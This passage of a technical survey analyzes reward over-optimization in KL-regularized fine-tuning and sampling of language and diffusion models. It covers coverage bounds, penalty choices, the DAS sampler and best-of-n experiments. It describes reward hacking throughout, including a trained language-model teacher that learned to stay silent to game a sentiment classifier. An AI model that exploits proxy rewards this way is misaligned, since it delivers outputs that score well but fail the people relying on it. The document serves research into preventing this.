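Developers usually know much less about the error than whether it has a bell curve or a power-law tail. They may know only its typical size on ordinary outputs. Let ε² be the mean squared error of the proxy under the base model, E_p0[(r − v)²]. For another distribution q, define the coverage coefficient

C = E_q[ q(x) / p0(x) ].

C is the average factor by which q increases the probability of the outputs it produces. C is 1 when q is the base model. A large C means that q often produces outputs the base model rarely produces, so coverage is poor.

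The average error under q is the average of (q/p0) · (r − v) under the base model. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average of a product by the square root of the product of the two mean squares. The mean square of q/p0 under the base model is C, so

|E_q[r] − E_q[v]| ≤ √(C · ε²).

In the three-outcome example, the proxy overrates the defective 0.1% of pictures by 3, so ε² is 0.009. At λ = 2.84, where the true reward peaks, C is about 14 and the bound is 0.35, compared with an actual average error of 0.30. At λ = 5, where the damage is greatest, C is 344 and the bound is 1.760, almost equal to the actual error of 1.757.

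Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, sharpen the bound by comparing gains over the base model. The gain in proxy reward and the gain in true reward differ by at most the standard deviation of the error times √(C − 1). The bound is therefore zero if the error is the same for every output or if q equals the base model. No smaller bound holds for every error of a given standard deviation, because an error that overrates each output in proportion to its relative increase in probability reaches this one.

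Dandapanthula and colleagues bound a different loss. Suppose a developer tilts by r instead of v, and scores the result by average true reward minus the KL penalty. The loss from using the wrong reward is at most

(λ/2) · M · Var(e),

where M is the largest factor by which any tilt between the two rewards multiplies an output's base probability. In the independent bell-curve case, the loss is exactly (λ/2) · Var(e). M therefore limits how much worse other errors of the same variance can be.

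All of these bounds depend on the error under the sampler's starting distribution, and accuracy on another test set may be a poor guide to it. Bakshi and Bose studied simulated robots that draw 256 candidate plans, all variations on a plan from a copied policy. A learned reward model scores the plans, and the planner weights them by the exponentiated score. These weights are the exact KL-regularized optimum over the 256 candidates, but the robot executes the first action of the weighted average plan instead of sampling one plan from them.

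In a task where the robot had to open a drawer, a reward model trained on 500 comparisons with simulated labels ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return across the robot's own candidate plans. Lowering the temperature cut the true return from 707 to 504. A reward model trained on 300 comparisons by one of the researchers had the best held-out accuracy, 97%, but the robot failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs at low temperature. Control runs suggested that the failure came from 55 pairs that the person had been unable to tell apart, which were the kind of close comparison the planner needed to get right.

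Poor coverage also limits methods that never compute a tilt. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider any procedure that can sample from the base model, look up its probabilities and query the proxy, with unlimited computation. For any such procedure and any feasible C of at least 16, they construct a true reward, a proxy with mean squared error at most ε² and a better distribution with coverage coefficient at most C, such that the procedure's average true reward falls short of the better distribution's by at least

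¼ · √(C · ε²).

With ε = 0.1 and C = 100, the shortfall is at least 0.25. Neither a perfect sampler nor a different penalty can remove it, because the proxy and the base model together don't determine which rare outputs are good.

### Is KL the wrong penalty?

The coverage coefficient can be enormous when the KL divergence is small. Take an output to which the base model gives probability e⁻⁵⁰, and let q produce it 1% of the time and otherwise behave like the base model. Then

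KL(q‖p0) ≈ 0.01 · ln(0.01/e⁻⁵⁰) + 0.99 · ln 0.99 = 0.44,

C ≈ 0.01² / e⁻⁵⁰ ≈ 5 · 10¹⁷.

If the proxy overrates this output by 1,000, the proxy's mean squared error under the base model rises by about 2 · 10⁻¹⁶, which no test could detect, but its average error under q rises by 10 because the output has probability 1% there. An exact tilt gives the output that probability if its reward advantage Δ is about 45β.

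Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, conclude that the KL penalty is too weak. They attribute over-optimization largely to algorithms that make poor use of the data behind the reward, rather than to an unavoidable effect of having limited data. They propose penalizing the chi-squared divergence, which is C − 1 up to a constant factor and so penalizes poor coverage directly. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the chi-squared optimum can multiply an output's probability by at most about 1 + 1/β = 11, compared with 22,000 for a KL tilt.

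The main example has four outputs. In one version, the base model produces a safe output 50% of the time, each of two rare outputs 0.5% of the time, and a worthless output the remaining 49%. The safe output has a true reward of 0.5, one rare output has 1, and the other has 0. If neither rare output appears in the training comparisons, nothing in the data distinguishes them, and the reward model may well assign the reward of 1 to the wrong output.

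With this mistaken reward and β = 0.1, the KL tilt produces the wrongly rated output 60% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.20, below the base model's 0.255. With the chi-squared penalty (β/2) · (C − 1) instead, the exact optimum produces that output 3.5% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.48. Part of this difference is due to scale, because β means something different under each penalty. But chi-squared still does better when each penalty uses its best β, with an average true reward of about 0.49, compared with 0.42 for KL.

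This example shows that the choice of penalty matters even with no optimizer error. Huang and Zhan's term "algorithmic" covers choosing the wrong objective as well as inaccurate training or sampling. Replacing KL with chi-squared changes the target distribution, and a perfect sampler and a perfect training run would both reach the new target. If a developer keeps the KL penalty and the faulty reward, a more accurate sampler still approaches the distribution that produces the bad output 60% of the time.

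The case for chi-squared also depends on what we assume about the error. If we know only its mean square, C is the right quantity, because the worst error of that size does as much harm as the bound allows. If the error's tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation s, the average error can change by at most s · √(2·KL), so a KL penalty limits the harm directly. Independent bell-curve errors never make an exact KL tilt harmful.

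Neither penalty did clearly better in the robot experiments. Bakshi and Bose plotted the true return against √KL and found that exponential and chi-squared weights gave similar returns at the same distance from the starting distribution. They concluded that chi-squared weights help mainly because they move the distribution less. This may also partly explain the steadier results under Rényi penalties, since those divergences are never smaller than KL for the same q.

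A weaker penalty than KL, such as a limit on total variation distance, would be worse. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. A 1% limit lets a model move 1% of its probability to the highest-scoring outputs, even if the base model never produces them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that only reward-maximizing actions become more likely under such a limit, which is why they prefer KL.

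### When the base model is an imitation

Cohen and colleagues have a separate objection to relying on the KL penalty. A base model imitates the people whose work it learned from, possibly imperfectly, so a fine-tuned model can stay close to it without behaving like them.

Suppose that professional photographers never publish a portrait with six fingers on one hand, and that the base model produces one 1% of the time but otherwise matches their work. The divergence of the photographers' distribution from the base model is then −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, so the base model imitates them very closely by this measure. A fine-tuned model identical to the base model would have zero KL penalty, but its divergence from the photographers would be infinite, because it makes pictures that they never would. Training a base model to predict human work only keeps the divergence of the human distribution from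 the model small, so the model can still produce outputs that its human sources would not, and a flawed reward may favour those.

The paper's main theorem is about an idealized imitator that assigns prior weight to every program that could explain human behaviour, with more weight on shorter programs. Some of these programs behave like the humans until some event happens for the first time, and then pursue the reward. Past data can't rule out such a program, so if it is only a few bits longer than an ordinary one, the imitator has to keep giving it some probability. A fine-tuned model can therefore switch to near-maximal reward after the event with a KL divergence from the imitator of roughly those extra bits. This divergence grows extremely slowly with more training data, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

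No real model reasons this way, so the researchers tested parts of the argument on a language model. They used Mixtral, an open model now several generations old, as both the base model and a simulated student. A copy trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher, and its reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. The network's design kept the total KL divergence over a conversation within 10 or 20 nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

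With 20 nats, the teacher learned to stay silent. The student then stayed silent too, and the classifier scored its empty replies as neutral, at 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns, because after those, more silence was likely under the base model. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only some of the time. A language model that compared transcripts chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat teacher in 89% of cases, and over the 10-nat teacher in 85%.

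The divergence from real conversations must have been larger than the divergence from Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues note that e¹⁰ is about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. When the teacher had a longer conversation with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A small average divergence per word therefore gives little assurance if the total is large.

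The trained teachers were not exact optima. An exact optimum with the same reward and budget would have an average sentiment score at least as high, though it might not use silence to achieve it. The researchers also say that the experiment leaves part of the theory untested, because silence is a simple strategy for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

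## Which failures come from the training algorithm or the sampler?

Training can produce a bad model even when the reward is sound. The clearest evidence comes from problems small enough for researchers to know the tilted distribution and compare it with what training produced.

### Fine-tuning that misses part of its target

Kim and colleagues, who developed the SMC sampler DAS, trained a small diffusion model to generate points in a plane in several Gaussian clusters. One version of their simple reward, −X²/100 − Y², favours points near the horizontal axis but varies little along it, so the tilted distribution still has several clusters. They fine-tuned the model with reinforcement learning and, separately, with direct backpropagation, which traces the reward's gradient back through the sampling steps. Both methods left some clusters empty, while DAS found all of them. The points from DAS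 were also closest to the target by earth mover's distance, the average distance points would have to move to turn one set into the other.

A follow-up experiment kept the objective the same, including the KL penalty, but varied whether the network started from pretrained or random weights and whether its design included the gradient of the target's log-density. Only the network that started from random weights and used the gradient covered every cluster. All four versions had the same optimum, so the missing clusters came entirely from optimizer error, not from the reward or the temperature.

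Kim and colleagues attribute the missing clusters to mode-seeking, since dropping a cluster lowers the objective only slightly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the network that covered every cluster was trained on the same objective. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual intuition about mode-seeking comes from restricted models, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks, and that a more flexible model can match both peaks.

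The starting point matters because the training program learns from the current model's own samples. If a cluster's share falls to 0.01%, it appears in only about one in 39 batches of 256 images. The program then gets almost no signal to raise the cluster's probability, even though doing so would improve the objective.

### How DAS samples

DAS scores a noisy image x_t by predicting the clean image and computing its reward, r̂(x_t). At each step, its particles aim at the distribution

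p_t(x_t) · exp( s_t · r̂(x_t) / β ),

where p_t is the base model's distribution of noisy images at that step, and the weight s_t rises from 0 to 1 during sampling. This gradual increase is called tempering. After k steps, s is 1.008^k − 1, capped at 1. It is 0.08 after 10 steps, 0.49 after 50, and reaches 1 after about 90 of the 100 steps. The reward therefore has little influence while the predicted images are still unreliable.

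Each particle takes an ordinary denoising step plus a nudge of

σ_t² · (s_{t−1}/β) · ∇r̂(x_t),

where σ_t is the standard deviation of the fresh noise in that step and ∇r̂ is the direction that raises the predicted reward fastest. DAS then reweights the particle as other SMC samplers do, with s_t · r̂(x_t) as its estimate of the look-ahead value. These weights are complete, so tempering changes how the particles travel but not the distribution that they approach as their number grows.

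DAS resamples only when the weights become very uneven. It measures this by the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. If one of 16 particles has 70% of the weight and the others have 2% each, the effective sample size is about 2.

Kim and colleagues prove that DAS approaches p* as the number of particles grows. They also prove that tempering never raises a certain upper bound on the sampling variance. Reducing this upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower variance, so the case for tempering depends on experiments.

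### The image experiments

Kim and colleagues applied DAS to Stable Diffusion v1.5 with two target rewards, the LAION aesthetic score and PickScore. They checked the results with two other models of human preference, HPSv2 and ImageReward. They also measured variety in two ways, by the spread of CLIP's summaries of the images and by the average perceptual difference between pairs of images, using the LPIPS network. All test prompts were new to the fine-tuned models.

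The fine-tuned models included DDPO, which uses reinforcement learning, and AlignProp, which uses direct backpropagation. They mostly scored high on the target but low on the held-out rewards and on variety, and AlignProp with a KL penalty did little better. Three methods that steer a single image with reward gradients had the opposite problem: they kept the variety but raised the target reward only a little. DAS did well on all three. Its results with PickScore as the target, including those for the larger model SDXL, were:

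| Measure | SD v1.5 | With DAS | SDXL | With DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (target) | 0.220 | 0.256 | 0.225 | 0.255 |
| HPSv2 | 0.284 | 0.303 | 0.285 | 0.306 |
| ImageReward | 0.41 | 1.06 | 0.82 | 1.40 |
| Variety (CLIP) | 46.0 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| Variety (LPIPS) | 0.662 | 0.647 | 0.568 | 0.608 |

The gap was even larger when the program could query the aesthetic score only 1,024 times. In this online setting, it trains a substitute reward model on the scores it has queried, generates images that the substitute rates highly, queries their real scores and repeats. The substitute's ratings include a bonus for images whose scores are uncertain, which encourages exploration. UCB and Bootstrap are two ways of estimating this uncertainty. Kim and colleagues compared DAS with SEIKO, which fine-tunes the diffusion model after each update.

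| Method | Aesthetic score (target) | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Variety (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO-UCB | 6.88 | 0.25 | −0.31 | 0.51 |
| DAS-UCB | 6.77 | 0.28 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | 6.51 | 0.25 | −1.01 | 0.49 |
| DAS-Bootstrap | 6.73 | 0.28 | 1.27 | 0.65 |

With UCB, the two methods reached similar aesthetic scores, but their ImageReward scores differed by 1.56 points. Methods with similar average proxy rewards can evidently produce very different images.

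Samplers can over-optimize too. When Kim and colleagues removed tempering from DAS, ImageReward was low even with 32 particles. With tempering, 4 or 8 particles were enough for high scores on both the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, and the images stayed closer to the base model's usual output. The two versions approach the same distribution in the limit, so their difference is sampler error. That error made the images worse here, although it protected soft best-of-n from a bad target in the earlier three-outcome example.

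### Does DAS avoid over-optimization by sampling exactly?

Kim and colleagues say that DAS can avoid over-optimization because it samples directly from the target distribution. Their experiments show that DAS made better images than these baselines, but the experiments support this explanation much less strongly.

Several of the baselines don't target p*. DDPO and plain AlignProp maximize the reward without a KL penalty, and DiffusionDPO was trained on a dataset of human choices between images instead of PickScore's scores. When DAS beats these methods, it could be because its target is milder.

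The closest comparison is between DAS and AlignProp with a KL penalty, where Kim and colleagues used the same coefficient for both. But they report that AlignProp usually ended in "severe reward collapse" and unrecognizable images even with the penalty, so they compared DAS with AlignProp checkpoints saved before the collapse. Those checkpoints may not be near the optimum for that coefficient. They also didn't match the methods by KL divergence from the base model.

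If the aesthetic score fell when the images collapsed, training failed, because such images would have both a low reward and a high KL penalty. If the score stayed high, the collapsed images might belong to the target distribution. DAS used β = 0.01 for the aesthetic score. At that temperature, an advantage of two points multiplies an image's relative probability by e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷. An exact tilt could then consist mostly of a high-scoring pattern that the base model would produce once in 10⁸⁰ images. A sampler with 16 particles might never find that pattern, and its images would look better because it didn't.

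There is also a simple way to see how far an exact tilt would have to be from the base model. Since ln(p*/p0) = r/β − ln Z, averaging both sides under p*, then under p0, and subtracting gives

KL(p*‖p0) + KL(p0‖p*) = ( E_p*[r] − E_p0[r] ) / β.

DAS raised PickScore by 0.036 at β = 0.0001. If it sampled the exact tilt, the two KL divergences between the base and tilted distributions would add up to 360, or 180 each if the scores were normally distributed. Images have so many dimensions that a model could move this far without an obvious loss of variety. But resampling 16 base-model images could not come close to such a target, so DAS would have to rely almost entirely on gradient guidance.

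If DAS reached the tilted distribution, it moved very far from the base model, and a fair comparison has to account for that. If it didn't, its good images are partly due to sampler error. Either way, its results don't show that exact sampling prevents reward hacking.

The held-out scores are also proxies. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward all predict human preferences, so they may share errors. A sharp drop in ImageReward is good evidence that the images have got worse, but a rise could come from the same flaw that raised PickScore. Kim and colleagues show sample images but no human ratings.

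A fairer experiment would tune each method to the same divergence from the base model and then ask people to compare the images. Language-model researchers can reach a target divergence by adjusting β during training. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work to fine-tune language models on human preferences raised β by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above its target and lowered it when the divergence was below. Runs with different random seeds therefore ended up with about the same divergence.

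For diffusion models, the divergence between whole trajectories can substitute for the divergence between finished images, although it may be larger. Measuring the image divergence would allow a direct test of optimizer error. At the same β, the method with the higher average reward minus β times the image divergence is closer to p*, regardless of how its images look.

### Missing penalties and moving references

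Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective stops training at a particular tilt. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the expected reward itself, which drives the policy towards collapse, an effect the KL penalty only counteracts.

A simple model of training shows how this works. Suppose that each output's log-probability rises at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average reward. The log of the ratio between two outputs then grows at the rate r(x) − r(y), so after training time t the distribution is

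p0(x) · exp( t · r(x) ) / Z.

In the idealized case, training without a KL penalty for time t gives an exact tilt of strength t. The run passes through all the tilted distributions in turn, so stopping it early has the same effect as choosing a temperature. A real network shares its weights across outputs and learns from small batches, so it will deviate from this sequence. Its result still depends on when training stops, so comparing an unpenalized model with a sampler at some fixed β is not very informative.

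The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* argues that standard updates can contribute to mode collapse by repeatedly reinforcing an action that the model already favours. It proposes a rule under which total reinforcement is finite.

Repeatedly replacing the reference with the current model strengthens the tilt less visibly, because the tilts add up, as described earlier. Some diffusion methods do this because their training signal becomes unreliable when the current model is far from the reference. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* warns that the model can drift and exploit the reward more if the reference follows it too closely, and proposes a second KL penalty that ties the model to the original one.

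The effect of this second penalty is easy to calculate for exact training. Let a be the weight on the divergence from the original base model and b the weight on the divergence from the previous round's model. If round k − 1 produced a tilt of strength λ_{k−1}, the next round produces

λ_k = ( 1 + b · λ_{k−1} ) / ( a + b ).

Starting from λ = 0, this gives

λ_k = (1/a) · ( 1 − ( b/(a + b) )^k ).

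| Rounds | λ with b = 0.1 and no anchor | λ with b = 0.1 and a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 61 |
| 50 | 500 | 99 |
| Limit | No limit | 100 |

Even a weak penalty for diverging from the original model therefore caps the strength at 1/a. The penalty for diverging from the previous model only determines how many rounds it takes to reach that cap.

SEIKO has both penalties, while DAS in the online experiment has only the one on the original model. If both used the same a and the same substitute reward, SEIKO's exact target would never be stronger than DAS's. Accumulated tilting then couldn't explain SEIKO's much lower ImageReward, so the online result is fairly good evidence of training error. Some doubt remains because each method trained its substitute reward on its own images, so the two rewards differed.

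*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* anchors fine-tuning to the pretrained model with classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt. Guidance changes the output distribution, so an exact sampler would have to tilt the guided model for the results to be comparable.

### Errors inside the sampler

Reward gradients can push an image away from anything the base model would make, but an exact tilt limits this shift. If the base model's images are normally distributed with variance σ² along some direction, and the reward rises by g per unit in that direction, the tilt moves the average by gσ²/β. The average therefore barely moves in directions where natural images hardly vary, such as faint pixel noise, unless the reward is extremely sensitive to them.

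Direct backpropagation without a KL penalty has no such restraint. A steered sampler relies on the denoising network to remove unnatural changes, but the network's errors leave some in place. In *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) warn that gradient guidance is prone to reward hacking because it differentiates the reward model directly. They also found that the error from scoring a single predicted image grows in proportion to λ. Lowering the temperature raises λ, so it tilts the target more strongly toward high reward but also makes the sampler less accurate.

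SMC can correct the error only if some particles are still good. If strong early nudges have pushed all 32 particles towards unnatural images, reweighting can only choose among bad particles. This plausibly explains why DAS did so badly without tempering.

Particle collapse, in which resampling fills a run with copies of a few particles, is a different problem. Kim, Shin and colleagues show it for the prompt "a photo of a yellow bird and a black motorcycle", for which SMC returned nearly identical images. In *Navigating the Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoff in Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, Su, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain that resampling is difficult to time because, once the predicted images are sharp enough to score reliably, the layout is mostly fixed and resampling can't change much. To address this, they start with many particles, reduce the number over time, and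 raise the reward's influence gradually, much as DAS does.

The particles in one SMC run can collapse to near-copies even when the sampler's distribution is varied. Running SMC 100 times with fresh noise and keeping one image from each run may still give 100 quite different images. To measure the variety of the distribution, a researcher has to compare images from separate runs.

The final selection step can also change the target distribution. Su and colleagues' algorithm returns the highest-scoring particle instead of drawing one in proportion to its weight. As the number of particles grows, the output moves past the tilted distribution towards the best score the sampler can find, so extra computation increases the optimization pressure. If reward hacking appears as such a method's budget grows, the selection rule may be the cause.

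### When the target itself lacks variety

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the optimizer does not cause every loss of variety. They start from the formula for the ratio of two outputs' probabilities under p*. If two outputs are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the higher-reward output is e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 · 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. Even a perfect sampler would in practice never return the lower-reward output.

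*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-regularized optimum gives every output a positive probability if the base model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but a positive probability can be too small, such as 10⁻⁴³, to add variety in practice.

Giving a rare output the same reward as a common one doesn't help it either, because tilting then leaves the ratio of their base-model probabilities unchanged at every temperature β. A rarer output with a higher reward becomes more likely than the common one when its reward advantage divided by β exceeds the logarithm of that ratio, with the common output's probability in the numerator. The same condition determines when an exploit overtakes a more common output.

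GX-Chen and colleagues tested this condition on a model that chooses one of 100 tokens, with a separate adjustable number for each, so it can represent any distribution over them. The two high-reward regions had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the logarithms of their base probabilities were −4.05 and −5.95. The condition predicts a switch at β = 0.25/1.9 = 0.132. After training, the model preferred the first region at β = 0.15 and the second at β = 0.10, as predicted, so the concentration here comes from the target.

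The same argument applies to kinds of image, except that the share of a kind depends on the average of exp(r/β) over its images, not just on its average reward. Suppose the base model draws crocodiles from the front and from the side equally often. Suppose also that the aesthetic scores of both views follow bell curves with the same spread, but the frontal views average 0.1 points more. At β = 0.01, the temperature that DAS used, an exact tilt would produce frontal views e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as often as side views. If the averages were equal but the side views had a wider spread, side views would be more common. An exact sampler might well produce less variety than DAS at this temperature, so the variety in DAS's images is not in itself a sign of accurate sampling.

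However, GX-Chen and colleagues' language-model evidence fits their explanation less well. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They trained it with several values of β and random seeds. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer. Most of those settled on 1, which was more likely under the base model.

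Answers 1 and 2 have the same reward, so by the paper's own formula the exact optimum keeps the base model's ratio between them, whatever the value of β. Runs that settle on 1 and runs that settle on 2 can't both have reached that single optimum. A model that started with a mixture of answers can't have reached it either if it ended with only one, so at least part of this collapse is optimizer error.

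The objective barely penalizes the error. Suppose the base model's correct answers are 70% ones and 30% twos. At temperature β = 0.001, always answering 1 scores 0.001 · ln(1/0.7) = 0.00036 below the optimum, and always answering 2 scores 0.0012 below it. Random variation in which answers appear in a batch can easily outweigh differences this small, and once an answer has become rare, it seldom appears in training. So a low temperature contributes to the collapse even when the collapsed distribution isn't the target.

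Their experiment with creative questions shows only a small loss of variety. They trained another model, Qwen3-1.7B, on a learned reward with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. The average number of distinct ideas per question fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and 3.88 with the other, and both changes are well within the standard error of about 0.25. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, while variety in wording rose.

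GX-Chen and colleagues state in the abstract of the published version that the objective reduces diversity "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". This is right for a low-temperature target with unequal rewards, where even a perfect sampler would lose diversity. The claim doesn't explain why a model loses one of two equally rewarded answers. Their remedy changes the target by adjusting the rewards so that all good outputs become equally likely under the optimum, which is separate from making training more accurate.

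### Telling the causes apart

In the table below, "exact sampling" means independent draws from p* with the original base model, the same proxy reward and the same β.

| Symptom | Would exact sampling remove it? | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| The model drops an output that is common under the base model and has the same reward as those it keeps | Yes | Compare the ratio of the outputs with the base model's ratio, and repeat the training with other seeds |
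| One kind of output dominates because it scores slightly higher | No | Multiply the base odds by the ratio of the two kinds' average exp(r/β) and see whether the result matches |
| Outputs keep getting worse during training without a KL penalty | Depends on the β chosen for the sampler | Compare with a tilt at the same divergence from the base model |
| Hacking grows each time the reference moves | Often, because the nominal β gives a weaker tilt | Measure the divergence from the original base model, or work out the accumulated λ |
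| Images become unrecognizable and the proxy reward falls | Yes, in general | Check whether average reward minus β times the divergence is below the base model's average reward |
| Images become unrecognizable but the proxy reward stays high | Only if their reward advantage is too small for their rarity | Compare the advantage divided by β with the logarithm of the base odds against such images |
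| Images from one SMC run are nearly identical | Yes, unless p* itself is that narrow | Check the effective sample size and compare images from separate runs |
| A steered sampler produces unnatural textures | Yes, if p* rarely contains them | Weaken the early nudges and add particles while keeping β fixed |
| A defect that is fairly common in base-model images becomes more common | No, if the proxy favours it | Reweight a large set of base-model images by exp(r/β), starting with weak tilts |
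| Held-out scores fall as an SMC sampler with complete weights gets more particles | No, if the fall continues as the sampler converges | Draw the final image by weight instead of taking the top scorer, and keep adding particles until the results settle |

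## What do experiments with exact or near-exact sampling find?

Limiting a model to a few possible outputs removes optimizer error from an experiment, because a program can then compute the tilted distribution directly. Wang and colleagues did this with ScienceQA, a benchmark of science questions with pictures and two to five answer options. They limited LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text, to replying with a single letter, so the normalizer Z is a sum of at most five terms and sampling from p* is exact.

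### Multiple-choice answers with a faulty proxy

The true reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 for any other. The synthetic proxy favoured the correct option on a chosen share of the questions and a wrong option on the rest, so the experimenters could set its accuracy to any level. They tuned the reward weight λ on 200 questions and measured accuracy on another 4,041.

LLaVA answered 63.4% of the questions correctly when it sampled from its base distribution and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer. As λ grows, the plain tilt's accuracy approaches that of following the proxy alone, because the base model gives every option some probability.

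Wang and colleagues report accuracy only at tuned weights and did not vary λ at a fixed error rate, but the end points of λ's range are enough to show reward hacking. With a proxy that is right half of the time, the best λ was above zero, so a mild tilt did better than no tilt on the tuning questions. As λ grows without limit, accuracy must fall to 50%, below the base model's 63.4%. The plain tilt therefore improves the answers at first and later makes them worse than the base model's, even with no optimizer error. The same is true for any proxy accuracy between about 40% and 63.4%. At 40% or below, the best non-negative λ was zero.

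The covariance rule explains the 40% threshold, which is roughly the accuracy of random guessing on ScienceQA. Suppose a question has k options, the base model gives the correct one probability p, and the proxy is right with probability a and otherwise picks evenly among the wrong options. The average covariance of true and proxy reward at λ = 0 is

p(1 − p) · ( a − (1 − a)/(k − 1) ),

which is positive exactly when a is greater than 1/k. A weak tilt helps whenever the proxy beats guessing, even if the proxy is much less accurate than the base model.

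To illustrate what a full sweep would look like, suppose as a simplification that every question has two options and the base model always gives the correct one a probability of 0.634.

| Proxy accuracy | λ = 0 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 62% | 56% | 51% | 50% |
| 60% | 63% | 65% | 63% | 61% | 60% |
| 70% | 63% | 69% | 71% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 63% | 72% | 78% | 80% | 80% |

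Accuracy climbs steadily towards 100% on questions where the proxy is right and falls steadily towards zero on questions where it is wrong. Only the average has a peak, because the climb starts from 63% and soon nears its limit, while accuracy on the other questions can still fall further.

These proxy errors are random mistakes, though. The proxy has no hidden exploit that the base model almost never produces, and five options leave little room for one. Wang and colleagues also did not fine-tune LLaVA on the same proxy, so the experiment shows that exact tilting can lead to reward hacking but does not compare it with fine-tuning. The comparison would be easy to add, since a program could compute the fine-tuned model's divergence from p* exactly on every question.

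Their second experiment used approximate sampling and combined four small language models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. One model generated up to 200 solutions per problem. The reward for each solution was a weighted sum of how likely the solution was under each of the four models, averaged over its tokens. They tuned the weights on 200 problems with known answers, then picked a solution either by soft best-of-n or by taking the one with the highest reward. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over sample sizes from 20 to 200.

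| Model generating the solutions | Base sampling | Soft best-of-n | Top score | Best ordinary best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 76.1 | 76.9 | 75.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 84.5 |

Choosing the response with the highest score beat sampling every time, by 0.4 to 2.6 points. The combined reward was evidently good enough that optimizing it more strongly than the tilted distribution does still helped. But the weights were chosen to make the reward agree with correct answers, so the result provides little evidence about rewards that nobody has checked.

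### A proxy that is wrong only at the top

Khalaf and colleagues first worked through a case that needs no sampling. Proxy scores x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true reward is proportional to x¹²(1 − x), scaled so that its maximum is 1. It peaks at a score of about 0.92 and falls to zero at 1. Under the exact tilt, the average true reward is 0.19 for λ = 0, 0.66 for λ = 12, 0.27 for λ = 100 and 0.03 for λ = 1,000. Under best-of-n, the average falls at nearly the same rate, from 0.68 for n = 12 to 0.27 for n = 100 and 0.03 for n = 1,000.

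The experimenters then tried real text, using Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, to generate 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post about dating after a long relationship. A reward model trained on human choices between summaries scored them all, and its score served as the true reward. The proxy was identical except that the experimenters reversed the order of the top-scoring 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of summaries.

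With both best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, the true reward peaked and then fell as the average number of samples grew, while the proxy reward kept rising. The Best-of-Poisson result is more relevant to exact tilting because the experimenters had converted all scores to ranks, and with rank rewards that sampler stays very close to the exact tilt.

Errors in the top 5% of outputs can have a large effect because these methods usually select from that group. The best of 50 samples comes from the top 5% about 92% of the time, as does the output of Best-of-Poisson with an average of 50 samples or of an exact tilt with λ = 50.

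When only the top 5% was wrong, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature gained about 10% over ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples onward. "True reward" in these plots is the chance that the selected summary beats a random one by at least 10%.

The size of that gain is hard to reconcile with the corruption formula printed in the paper. The formula gives the highest proxy score to the summary at the bottom edge of the reversed group. With 5% corruption, that summary is still better than 95% of the others, so even unlimited selection would end far above the base model. Tuning could then gain only about 5% if the 10% margin is measured on ranks. The code may have used a harsher corruption than the formula describes, but either version would produce the rise and fall.

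### Trained proxies

A reversed ranking is artificial, so Khalaf and colleagues also used proxies whose errors came from training, following a setup by Coste and colleagues. Their gold reward model was one other researchers had trained on human preferences. They used its scores to label pairs of responses, then trained much smaller reward models on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 of those pairs. In half of the runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. With four random seeds per setting, this produced 32 proxies, each of which scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

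With some proxies, the true reward showed the familiar peak and decline. With others, it fell from the first extra sample, so the base model was the best choice. In a few runs, it fell or stayed flat for a long stretch and then rose at large sample counts. Hacking was more pronounced with flipped labels and more common in proxies trained on less data. The paper suggests that proxies trained on more data may show their errors earlier, so the true reward declines immediately instead of peaking first.

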